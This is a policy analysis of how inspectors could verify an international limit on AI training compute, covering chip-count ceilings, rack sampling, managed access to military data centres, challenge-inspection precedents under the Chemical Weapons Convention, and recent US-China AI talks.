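Some AI developers already make this argument about their own models. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, estimates that the largest took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It adds that the chips could not have exceeded 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP even at full speed, so the model falls below the threshold either way.

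Chips in real training runs perform well below their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its chips averaged about 21 per cent of their peak in the main training phase and reached 31 per cent at best. Baker and colleagues say that about 50 per cent is common. Inspectors can ignore this gap when they calculate a ceiling, and it gives them a margin of safety.

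The inspectors also have to establish how long the run lasted, which is harder than counting chips. The ministry might have carried on training after day 90. But if the cluster had no power before day 1, the chips could have done at most 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the inspectors leave on day 101, even running nonstop. The chips could not pass 10²⁶ FLOP until day 116. If the inspectors came after a year, the ceiling would be 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they would have to rely on the ministry's logs to show when the run ended. A state that is suspicious of a new cluster therefore has a good reason to request an inspection early.

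Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors will probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training at a data centre. That seems right for large sites and old clusters. The ceiling is useful in other cases, where the chips have not had enough time to exceed the limit.

### Which chip, and which numbers?

The assumed peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second is reasonable for the H100, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* uses the same figure for the H100's calculations with 16-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10¹⁵, which is close to Nvidia's published figure for 8-bit arithmetic. Numbers stored in 8 bits are less precise than those stored in 16, but a chip designed for both formats can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

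Other chips differ much more. *Thomson* lists a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. *Piccolo* (2026), which describes models trained on Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E, lists a 16-bit peak of 1.23 × 10¹⁴ for that chip.

| Chip and assumed peak (FLOP per second) | Ceiling for 10,000 chips over 90 days | Most chips that stay below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E, 1.23 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 104,550 |
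| H100 with 16-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,860 |
| H100, higher figure, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6,490 |
| B200, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5,710 |

So the simple answer holds only if the ministry has H100s or slower chips and trained with 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 10,000 B200s could pass the limit on day 52, so inspectors would learn almost nothing by counting chips without confirming their type.

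An agreement could count operations in all number formats equally, in which case inspectors should use the chip's highest peak speed in any format suitable for training. This is safe but clears fewer sites. The agreement could instead count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, which would make the ceiling about the same in both formats, but states might then train in 8 bits to get a stronger model under the same limit.

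Inspectors can normally identify a chip from its part number and appearance. But Baker and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might help its own government by understating a chip's speed. They suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or removing its layers and scanning the circuits, which would destroy it. This would be excessive for a widely sold chip like the H100, but inspectors might have no other way to estimate the speed of a chip made only for one country's armed forces.

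### Outside the building

As under the CWC, the rival state must explain its concern and cite the provisions at stake. Here it must also say what it thinks the true figure is. Since inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will work, an accusation about 20,000 chips justifies counting chips but not reading the training data.

The inspectors keep the right under Part X (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) to confirm with location-finding equipment that they are at the correct site. They can do this at the gate and leave the device there, since the ministry probably won't want a foreign radio receiver near its servers.

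The perimeter also stays, so that both sides know which buildings the inspectors may ask about. For a data centre, the ministry must also declare every power cable and data link that crosses the perimeter. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and suggest checking the electricity figures against the cooling equipment. The team can make some of these checks from the 50-metre band outside the perimeter, before it enters a building.

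The inspectors also keep watching the exits, because they would notice lorries carrying away the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 chips. The CWC's exemption for private cars can stay, since staff could not remove enough servers by car in a day to change the result.

The inspectors also need to keep watch inside the buildings. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that during an inspection a host could move chips into rooms the inspectors will not visit again. He suggests posting inspectors at room exits as well as site exits, and examining anything that leaves a room they have not yet checked.

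The rival state's observer can stay at the perimeter and recommend places to look. If an informant has told the observer that the extra chips are in the east wing, the inspectors can start there.

### The briefing and the sealed list

As under the CWC, the hosts brief the inspectors for up to three hours, giving them a scale map and telling them which equipment is sensitive.

The ministry must also hand over a list of all 1,040 racks, with the type, number and serial numbers of any AI chips in each. The inspectors may consult the list only on site. Before they choose any racks, they calculate the list's hash and keep a copy of the hash. Otherwise the ministry could wait to see which racks they chose and then correct those entries.

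### Counting chips and opening racks

The ministry may not shroud the declared cluster, although the CWC would allow it. It may turn off the screens and tape over labels that name a project, a military unit or a network address, but it must leave part numbers and serial numbers visible.

Logging off can stay as well, though the ministry then has to interrupt its work on each server that the inspectors open.

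The inspectors first walk through every hall, count the racks and compare the rooms with the map. Baker recommends also checking areas that are supposed to contain no chips, and looking for secret rooms. The inspectors open a sample of racks only after these checks.

#### The chance of finding a false rack

The inspectors choose 60 of the 1,000 racks in the main halls, for example by drawing numbered balls while the hosts watch. If N is the number of racks, k the number that the ministry has misdeclared and n the number the inspectors open, their chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack is:

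1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n racks from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only correctly declared racks.

If 50 racks are misdeclared, the inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is misdeclared, their chance is 6 per cent, and they would have to open 950 racks to raise it to 95 per cent. Baker makes the general point that random checks work quickly when a violation involves many items and the total number of items is not vastly larger than the number in violation.

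Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the accusation. A rack with two extra servers holds 16 extra chips, so even 50 such racks would add only 800 and raise the 90-day ceiling to 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ministry would have made a false declaration but stayed within the compute limit.

To reach 10²⁶ by day 101, the ministry would need about 1,460 extra chips, or 92 misdeclared racks. The inspectors would have a 99.7 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. But some newer racks hold 72 chips, so the ministry could fit all the extra chips into 21 racks, and the chance of opening one would fall to about 73 per cent. Such dense racks need much thicker power cables and more cooling. The inspectors should look for both on their first walk and open any suspicious rack as well as the random ones.

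Choosing at random is fairer here than it was in the fictional laboratory where inspectors saw five of 15 rooms, because AI racks are nearly identical and the inspectors will have walked past all of them. At 20 minutes per rack, one group could inspect the 60 racks in 20 hours, and two groups could do it in 10. That would leave at least 64 of the 84 hours for other work.

For each chip in the sample, the inspectors compare the serial number with the sealed list. A match also shows that the ministry still has the chip. If the ministry does not want the inspectors to handle servers in the hall, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests taking the servers to a neutral site after the host has removed their storage.

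Inspectors could one day use a different kind of sampling to find out what the chips had done. The same proposal calculates that examining about 60 of a state's 100,000 chips a year would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a chip used in a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But this assumes that every chip keeps tamper-resistant records of the weights in its memory, and the ministry's chips keep no such records.

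#### The locked hall

The ministry says that the 40 racks in the locked hall contain no AI chips, and it does not want a foreign team near its intercepted messages. The CWC allows a site, in exceptional cases, to admit only individual inspectors to certain areas, and that measure fits this situation well. The team chooses one inspector to go in, while another watches the door.

The inspector opens 20 of the 40 racks at random and looks for AI chips, without needing to touch the storage or read a label. If five of the 40 racks contained AI chips, this check would find at least one of the five about 98 per cent of the time. It has to be separate from the main sample because inspectors drawing 60 racks from all 1,040 would, on average, pick only two from this hall.

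If only one inspector enters the hall, nobody can confirm what that person saw. The inspector might misidentify a chip or later be accused of spying. If the ministry refuses even this visit, it must address the same suspicion another way, for example by letting the team measure the hall's power supply from outside. The main cluster needs about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so a hall that can draw only 200 kilowatts could run about 170 such chips, far too few to affect the result. The inspectors could reasonably accept this measurement instead of entering the hall.

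### Records and interviews

By day 100, the inspectors know how many chips are at the site. The rival state might say that the site had 20,000 during the run, and that the ministry removed half of them before anyone asked for an inspection. The inspectors can't check this by counting the chips that remain, so they turn to records.

The inspectors ask for the electricity bills, the suppliers' invoices and the daily logs whose hashes the treaty body already holds. The bills should show almost no consumption before day 1 and about 26,000 megawatt-hours over the 90 days. A cluster of 20,000 chips at full load would have used twice as much. Wasil and colleagues caution that energy readings may reveal only large violations, but doubling the cluster would be one. The invoices should show when the chips arrived and how many there were.

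CWC inspectors can ask for documents, and the state can negotiate over what it provides. An AI agreement should make these records compulsory, because inspectors can't confirm the run's length without them. It can leave other documents to negotiation. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors audit training records and possibly review the developer's code. Inspectors don't need to do either here, since neither would change the ceiling.

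Inspections would also keep interviews, with changes to protect the employees being interviewed. The most useful witnesses may be the electricians and technicians, who know how many racks they connected and when, and may know nothing about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing every employee for the same length of time, so that the host cannot tell who had more to say. They also suggest that the two sides agree on the permitted questions beforehand. An employee could then report an inspector who asked about the intercepted messages.

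Staff who do know about the run could check the declaration without describing their work. Baker and colleagues outline a simple way to do this:

1. The ministry loads its declaration onto a computer in a room that both sides guard.
2. An employee reads the part about his or her own work. Representatives of both sides are present but cannot see the screen.
3. The employee tells the inspectors whether that part is accurate.
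4. The inspectors take away only the hash of the declaration, to confirm that it is the one the ministry submitted.

A loyal employee can still lie to the inspectors. The ministry could also send people who never worked on the project, though the inspectors might notice if these people lacked the knowledge required for the jobs they claimed to do.

If the chips are H100s that trained with 16-bit numbers, and the chip count, bills and invoices agree, the inspectors can report that no run at this site exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. They still don't know whether the model translates documents or whether the ministry's figure of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is correct.

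### If there are 20,000 chips

Suppose the ministry had declared 20,000 chips and the count confirmed it. Those chips could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, so the inspectors could no longer clear the site by counting chips alone.

The run would have broken the limit only if the chips had averaged more than 64 per cent of their peak. At the 50 per cent that Baker and colleagues call common, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁵. That is not enough to show that the ministry probably complied, because Baker and colleagues also say that utilisation can reach around 90 per cent in some kinds of work, and the figures in *Thomson* imply about 65 per cent. A skilled ministry might also reach 65 per cent, which would break the limit.

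Electricity readings may not settle it either. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's power use does not rise in proportion to its speed. Chips that run more slowly often do more work per unit of energy. If the bills show that the 20,000 chips drew half their full power on average, the chips might have done well over half the work they could have done. The inspectors would need to test the same type of chip at several speeds before they could use the bills to calculate an upper limit on the compute used.

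Re-execution would help more. Suppose the ministry had declared a run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The trusted cluster would repeat parts of it and measure how many chip-hours the whole run must have taken. The inspectors could then assume, as a worst case, that the chips spent any remaining time training the same model at full speed. If the declared run accounted for at least 76 per cent of the available chip-hours, the total would still be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

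*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same approach, in which a data centre shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, and warns that it will be hard to do reliably. No trusted cluster of this kind exists yet, so in 2026 the inspection of 20,000 chips would most likely be inconclusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, which is fair for counting hardware, but inspectors need more than a count at a site large enough to break the limit.

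### A run continued at another site

At both sizes, the most serious gap is that training could continue at another site while inspectors at the first found nothing wrong. On day 91, an officer could copy the unfinished model onto a portable drive and take it to another data centre. If the first site had used 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a second site with 10,000 chips working at the same rate could bring the total to 10²⁶ in about 200 days.

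The two sites could also train the model together, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that even clusters of 5,000 chips may need monitoring.

The rule suggested earlier for split runs, which counts all the compute behind a model, would also cover these cases. It has a precedent in domestic rules. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, European developers must add up the compute from every stage that contributes to a model's weights, including later fine-tuning. But counting all the compute would not give inspectors a way to find the other sites.

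Hashes could help inspectors link runs at different declared sites. Each site would record hashes of a run's starting and final weights. If the final hash at one site matched the starting hash at another, the second run would be a continuation of the first. A mismatch would not rule out a continuation, because changing a single weight would change the hash. If the treaty body had chosen the random starting weights and the inspectors could repeat the first training steps, they could be more confident that the ministry's run had not begun elsewhere. They still could not show that nobody had continued it later.

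The agreement could also apply the safety margin mentioned earlier by halving the limit for each site. At most 6,430 H100s running for 90 days would then pass the simple check, so the ministry's 10,000 would fail it. Three sites that each stayed within the halved limit could still exceed the total together.

For undeclared sites, the inspectors depend on other people's information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, and that the facilities it had identified held only 15 per cent of them. Most of the rest had a known owner, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, did not, and the ministry would need only 10,000.

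### What the report should say

An AI treaty body could keep the CWC's rule that the inspection team must assess the access and cooperation it received. The CWC also puts detailed information about the suspicion in an appendix that the Technical Secretariat keeps under protection, and the same arrangement would work for AI inspections. The version of the report for member states could then state that the number of chips was below the number needed to reach the limit, with the exact figure left in the appendix.

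If the team finds no violation, it should report only on what it checked. For the 10,000 chips, it could report that no run at this site exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP between day 1 and day 101. It should not report that the state complied with the agreement, because it did not look anywhere else.

Percentages in the report also need careful explanation. The 96 per cent in the rack check is the chance of finding at least one false rack if 50 racks were false. A foreign minister reading the report might well mistake it for the chance that the ministry told the truth.

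An unclear result is harder to word. "No violation found" would sound like an acquittal, while "unable to confirm compliance" would sound like an accusation, even if the ministry had done all that the inspectors asked. The report on the 20,000 chips could instead say:

> The team counted 20,000 chips. In 90 days these chips could have carried out up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the limit. The team found no evidence of a run above the limit but cannot rule one out, because it has no approved way to measure how much of this capacity the ministry used. The ministry opened every rack the team selected and provided all the records the agreement requires. The team did not examine any other site.

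This wording attributes the doubt to the lack of a method. If the ministry had refused to open 12 of the 60 racks, the report should give that number, describe what the ministry offered instead and explain whether it addressed the suspicion. If the ministry had lost its logs, the report should list the missing days and state whether the treaty body held hashes for them. Governments will respond differently to a refusal, missing logs and an instrument that nobody has built, so the report should not describe all three as "inconclusive".

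The report can also include a recommended next step. Baker and colleagues list options ranging from a request for clarification to a closer investigation and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the cluster. For the 20,000 chips, inspectors could reasonably start by asking the ministry to keep its checkpoints and training data until a trusted cluster is available. The ministry would need some storage for this but would reveal nothing in the meantime.

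## Would states with secret AI programmes accept such inspections and use them?

The hypothetical inspection of the ministry's cluster went ahead because a rival state requested it and the ministry let the team in. Members of the CWC have had the right to request inspections of each other since 1997, but they have never used it, even while openly accusing each other of keeping chemical weapons.

### Accusations without inspections

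By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Iran had denied it. Cuba had accused the United States of violations at the Guantánamo Bay naval base. Tucker noted at the time that none of these accusations had led to a request for a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, was still urging governments to make the first request. None has become public since, and a request would be hard to keep secret because it goes to the whole Executive Council.

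#### Iran

In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Inspectors could have tested the claim, but the United States never asked them to. According to Greengarden, Tucker suspected that the United States did not want to disclose the intelligence behind the allegation.

The United States interprets the treaty as letting the requesting state withhold sensitive intelligence. Naming the site is the greater danger to a source. If a request names a bunker that only six officers knew about, the accused state can narrow its search for the source to those six.

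A state that accused another over an AI site would face the same risk. In the invented inspection, the rival state had to say how many chips it believed the ministry had. A figure based on satellite images would reveal little about its source, but one from an electrician who had worked in the hall could lead to that person's imprisonment.

#### Syria

In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden takes up arms control specialist Paul Walker's question of why the three governments had not sent inspectors to these sites if they knew enough to aim missiles at them.

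Protecting sources is only part of the answer, since bombing a building also reveals that someone suspected it. Another part may be that the OPCW was already inspecting one of the three sites, the Barzah research centre, twice a year under a separate Council decision. Its two visits had found no scheduled chemicals. Syria had postponed the first visit, which gave it more than five weeks to prepare, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria far less time to prepare, although Greengarden accepts that Syria might have refused it.

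The accusers also had to consider that Syria could have retaliated by requesting an inspection of an American base. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a joint request, so that no single one became the target, and he expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That seems too optimistic, because blocking a request takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes. Greengarden argues that Syria's supporters could not have gathered that many to stop an American request, but the United States would have needed the same number to stop a Syrian one.

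Russia and China also protected Syria in the UN Security Council. Both vetoed sanctions, and Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. Neither country could have vetoed a challenge inspection, but they could have prevented the Security Council from acting on the result. If inspectors had found nothing, Syria would have presented their report as proof of innocence. The requesting states would therefore have taken a considerable political risk for a small chance of changing anything.

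Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer the right stayed unused, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof other states would expect. The right may still have deterred some governments from cheating, though the record would not show this, but it did not deter Syria from keeping undeclared weapons.

### National limits on access

The CWC does not allow a state to refuse a challenge inspection, but section 307 of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The president does not need the agreement of a court or the OPCW.

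A refusal would still break the treaty, because under international law a state cannot use its own statute to excuse a breach. The Act therefore protects American officials under domestic law but does not change what the United States owes other governments. No president has had to decide whether to use it to refuse a challenge inspection. But other governments could cite the Act if the United States complained that they had denied inspectors access.

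The United States took a different approach with the IAEA. An Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the agency more information and access than its basic inspections do. The US protocol, in force since 2009, excludes activities of direct national security significance and the places and information associated with them. The IAEA accepted this wording, so the United States does not violate the agreement when it keeps inspectors out of a weapons laboratory.

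This exclusion does little harm to the nuclear system, because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and the IAEA is not trying to show that it has no nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons can limit access under their own protocols through a form of managed access, but they have no such general exclusion. An AI agreement with the American wording would exempt the ministry's translation run entirely, even though the agreement required the ministry to declare it.

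An American president would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify an AI treaty, and senators would probably ask for something similar. Negotiators would do better to settle the wording in the treaty than to leave it to national laws. Each side would then at least know in advance where inspectors could be refused access.

### When reassurance and exposure come together

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for why arms control is so rare, and Daley applies it to AI. A state will accept limits only if it can see that its rival is keeping to them. But the access that lets the rival check the state's compliance in turn may also show it where the state is vulnerable, and the rival could use that knowledge in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would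 prefer one.

The two versions of the ministry's cluster show how much its decision depends on the details, since the rule, the rival and the model were the same in both. The ministry might accept the inspection of 10,000 chips because it would reveal little more than the size of the cluster, which a rival could already estimate from the cluster's power supply. It might refuse the inspection of 20,000 chips because that would require its secret records.

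Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology to show why some weapons are easier to limit than others. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so a rival can count silos by satellite. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may be in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places large AI clusters between the two. They are as visible from outside as heavy industry, but permitted and prohibited work inside them can look much the same.

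Rivals have sometimes accepted close monitoring of military industry. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is good evidence that two hostile governments can tolerate each other's inspectors at a secret site. But the inspectors were there to check that no banned missile left the factory, which they could do from the gate. Watching the gate of a data centre would not reveal whether a finished model had left, because it can be sent out over a cable.

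The argument also assumes that both sides want an agreement. Daley imagines two governments that expect to stay close to each other in AI and would rather avoid surprises. If one believed that a short lead would give it a lasting advantage, it would not want to warn its rival, however well the inspections protected its secrets.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that new instruments could make the problem worse, even if they let inspectors learn more about compliance while seeing less of everything else. His argument starts with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

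Inspectors were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgement, not a scientific one, about how much doubt a government would accept and how much foreign access it would allow. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always describe another way to cheat. For example, a state could explode a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the signal. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how critics used such uncertainty to argue that no ban could be verified, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be.

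For AI, Daley expects these pressures to reinforce each other:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data, so it restricts what it provides.
2. The rival becomes less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. The rival asks for more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

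Software that can recognise a banned run from limited data can also extract more secrets from the same data. It might combine a site's power readings with satellite images, job advertisements and chip deliveries to work out when the next military model will be ready. The rival can also keep the readings and analyse them again years later with better software, so a cautious ministry would have to consider what its data might reveal in future as well as now.

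#### Replies to the argument

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that an agreement should use monitoring methods that separate the finding on compliance from all other information. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not meant to see is not enough. Daley points to research that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but he accepts that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

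Daley also wants both sides to test possible ways of cheating before they negotiate, using agreed assumptions and repeating the tests independently. A critic who claimed that a state could hide a run would then have to say how, and others could compare the claim with the test results. For nuclear tests, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete test ban. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

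He expects these measures to slow the cycle without ending it. That may be too pessimistic for simple checks such as a chip count. Once a rival knows the number and type of chips at a site, better software can extract little more from the count. The argument is much stronger for continuous power readings, logs and network traffic, which contain patterns that a future analyst might learn to interpret.

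Better intelligence can also make inspections easier to accept. If a rival can already estimate the ministry's computing power from outside, the ministry loses less by letting inspectors confirm it. Improved analysis would narrow the range of possible agreements for some secrets and widen it for others. Governments could start by letting inspectors confirm facts that their rivals have mostly worked out.

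### Who could start an AI inspection?

If states are reluctant to accuse each other, an AI agreement could let someone else initiate inspections. Two proposals do this in different ways. *Article X* covers challenge inspections in a draft treaty from MIRI, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University outline a new inspection body.

| | CWC | MIRI's draft treaty | Uppsala proposal |
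|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an inspection | A member's request | A member's request or the agency's own analysis | Unusual data, a member's request or a routine visit |
| Role of the council | Can stop it by a three-quarters vote | Must approve it by a majority | Not specified |
| Time before access | Up to 108 hours after arrival at an undeclared site | 24 hours after the agency calls for it | Not specified |
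| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each member's territory | Not specified |
| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Inspectors must protect sensitive information | Not specified |

#### MIRI's draft treaty

Under MIRI's draft, the new agency would collect information from national intelligence services and whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect from retaliation and offer asylum. Its council could then propose an inspection without waiting for a government to make an accusation. This would help a state that had good evidence but did not want to be seen using it.

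The MIRI draft would make it easier to raise a suspicion, but its voting rule would make it harder to act on one. On a council of 41, a CWC inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 members vote to stop it. Under the MIRI rule, the same inspection would need 21 members to vote for it, which a country with many allies or trading partners could often prevent.

Once the council had approved an inspection, the state could delay or limit access much less than under the CWC. It would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials from the agency or another member could search any person or vehicle leaving. The CWC forbids searches of departing staff, and a ministry would strongly object to a rival's officials searching its intelligence officers.

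*Article X* requires inspectors to take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. It does not list protective measures the state may take or set out a procedure for negotiating access to a room. Both the inspected state and the state that called for the inspection must approve the inspectors, which offers some protection against spies. But the requirement to take care amounts to a promise from the inspectors, and Daley considers that kind of safeguard inadequate. The draft would be more acceptable to a military site if it borrowed the CWC's rules on managed access and adapted them for computers.

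The limit of 20 inspections a year would protect a state from harassment, and the council could change it by majority vote. Like the annual quotas of three and seven proposed in the 1963 test ban talks, the number is a political choice. A rival that suspected 60 sites would need three years to inspect them all.

#### Automatic triggers

The Uppsala group argues that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. It therefore proposes automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators chose to share. If the data passed an agreed threshold, an inspection could follow without any state making an accusation.

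This would remove two of the obstacles that arose with Iran and Syria. No government would have to expose a source, and the inspected state would have nobody in particular to retaliate against. A patron could still protect the violator after the inspection, but would find it harder to dismiss the case as an enemy's invention.

Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms. If the network checked 500 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them every month, it would raise 60 false alarms a year, each of which could bring inspectors to a compliant site. The agency could ask for an explanation before sending a team, but an intelligence agency might be unable to explain a sudden rise in activity without revealing an operation.

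The network would also provide the least information about the sites that worry rivals most. A base with its own generators might not appear in the grid data, and its operators would be unlikely to volunteer readings. Automatic triggers would therefore work best for commercial data centres, and states would still need a way to request inspections of secret sites.

An agreement between only two countries might not have a neutral inspectorate. In the Uppsala group's database of 33 arms control treaties, bilateral agreements use inspectors from the parties 95 per cent of the time. The CWC keeps nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state off the team. An American-Chinese agreement on the bilateral model would instead send each country's officials into the other's military data centres, so managed access would have to be stricter.

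### Separating or exempting military sites

Scher and Thiergart advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that they have fewer things to cover during inspections.

Housing a cluster in a separate building rather than on a base would protect the base's secrets but not those inside the cluster, such as the ministry's intercepted messages. It would help more if states also kept large training runs on one cluster and the military's daily use of finished models on another. The ministry could pause a training run for an inspection, but commanders could not easily switch off a system they were using in a war.

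This would cost money and go against the current practice of running commercial AI on existing military networks. A government could apply the advice to new buildings fairly cheaply, but in old buildings it would have to move equipment and secure new lines.

States could instead exempt military sites. An agreement would then be much easier to sign and would still cover commercial developers, who train the best-known models. But a state could move a prohibited run to an exempt building. It might not even have to move the chips if it could reclassify a commercial data hall as military. The US government has already argued in court that national security requires commercial AI data centres in Mississippi.

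A limited exemption would be safer. An agreement could let each state keep a total of about 3,170 H100 chips at sites closed to inspectors. Working at their 16-bit peak, that many chips would need a full year to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP limit used in the invented inspection. The number would have to be lower for faster chips, and a run that continued into a second year could still break the limit.

Other states would then need to know that the exempt sites held no more chips than the allowance. The allowed chips would draw about 3.8 megawatts at the ministry's rate of 1.2 kilowatts each. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre only at roughly 10 megawatts or more. Inspectors could check the power supply from outside if they knew where the sites were. They could not rule out another site that the state had left off the list, so the agreement would still depend on tracing chips from the factory.

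A complete exemption would suit an agreement meant to make commercial AI safer, but it would defeat one meant to reassure rivals about each other's military programmes, because the exempt sites would be the ones the rivals were worried about.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to such an agreement, held official talks on AI in May 2024, in Geneva, and again in September 2026, but they have not disclosed any discussion of inspections in the recent talks. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes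 the September talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva meeting came earlier.

Days later, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while China calls it AI in its statement. The next exchange was due in November, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

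Before leaving for China that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Sharing a test method is much less intrusive than letting a rival confirm the results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue.

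Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

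That promise would be harder to verify than a limit on training. Inspectors can count chips in peacetime, but to check who authorised a strike they would need access to command records or to a headquarters during a conflict. Even with that access, they might be unable to tell whether an officer who approved an order had considered the decision or merely accepted the software's recommendation. The promise may still be useful as a public standard, but it provides no precedent for access to a secret site.

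In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists told VOA they expected the talks to produce a way to report incidents, not a general system of AI governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. At a separate event, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By Daley's argument, such a close race could also give both governments a reason to want warning, because neither could be sure a lead would last.

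While American export controls remained, China would also have reason to refuse even a simple chip count, unless the inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers without passing them to Washington. In November, AsiaOne reported that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under American licences. If inspectors found more advanced Nvidia chips at a Chinese military site, the serial numbers could help the United States trace how they got there.

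Researchers have started to discuss verification more directly. On 24 November, American, Chinese and other authors published a joint paper on the possibilities and limits of US-Chinese cooperation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could let the two governments make a wider range of safety commitments, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping them. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but the tests Daley proposes could begin with unofficial work like this.
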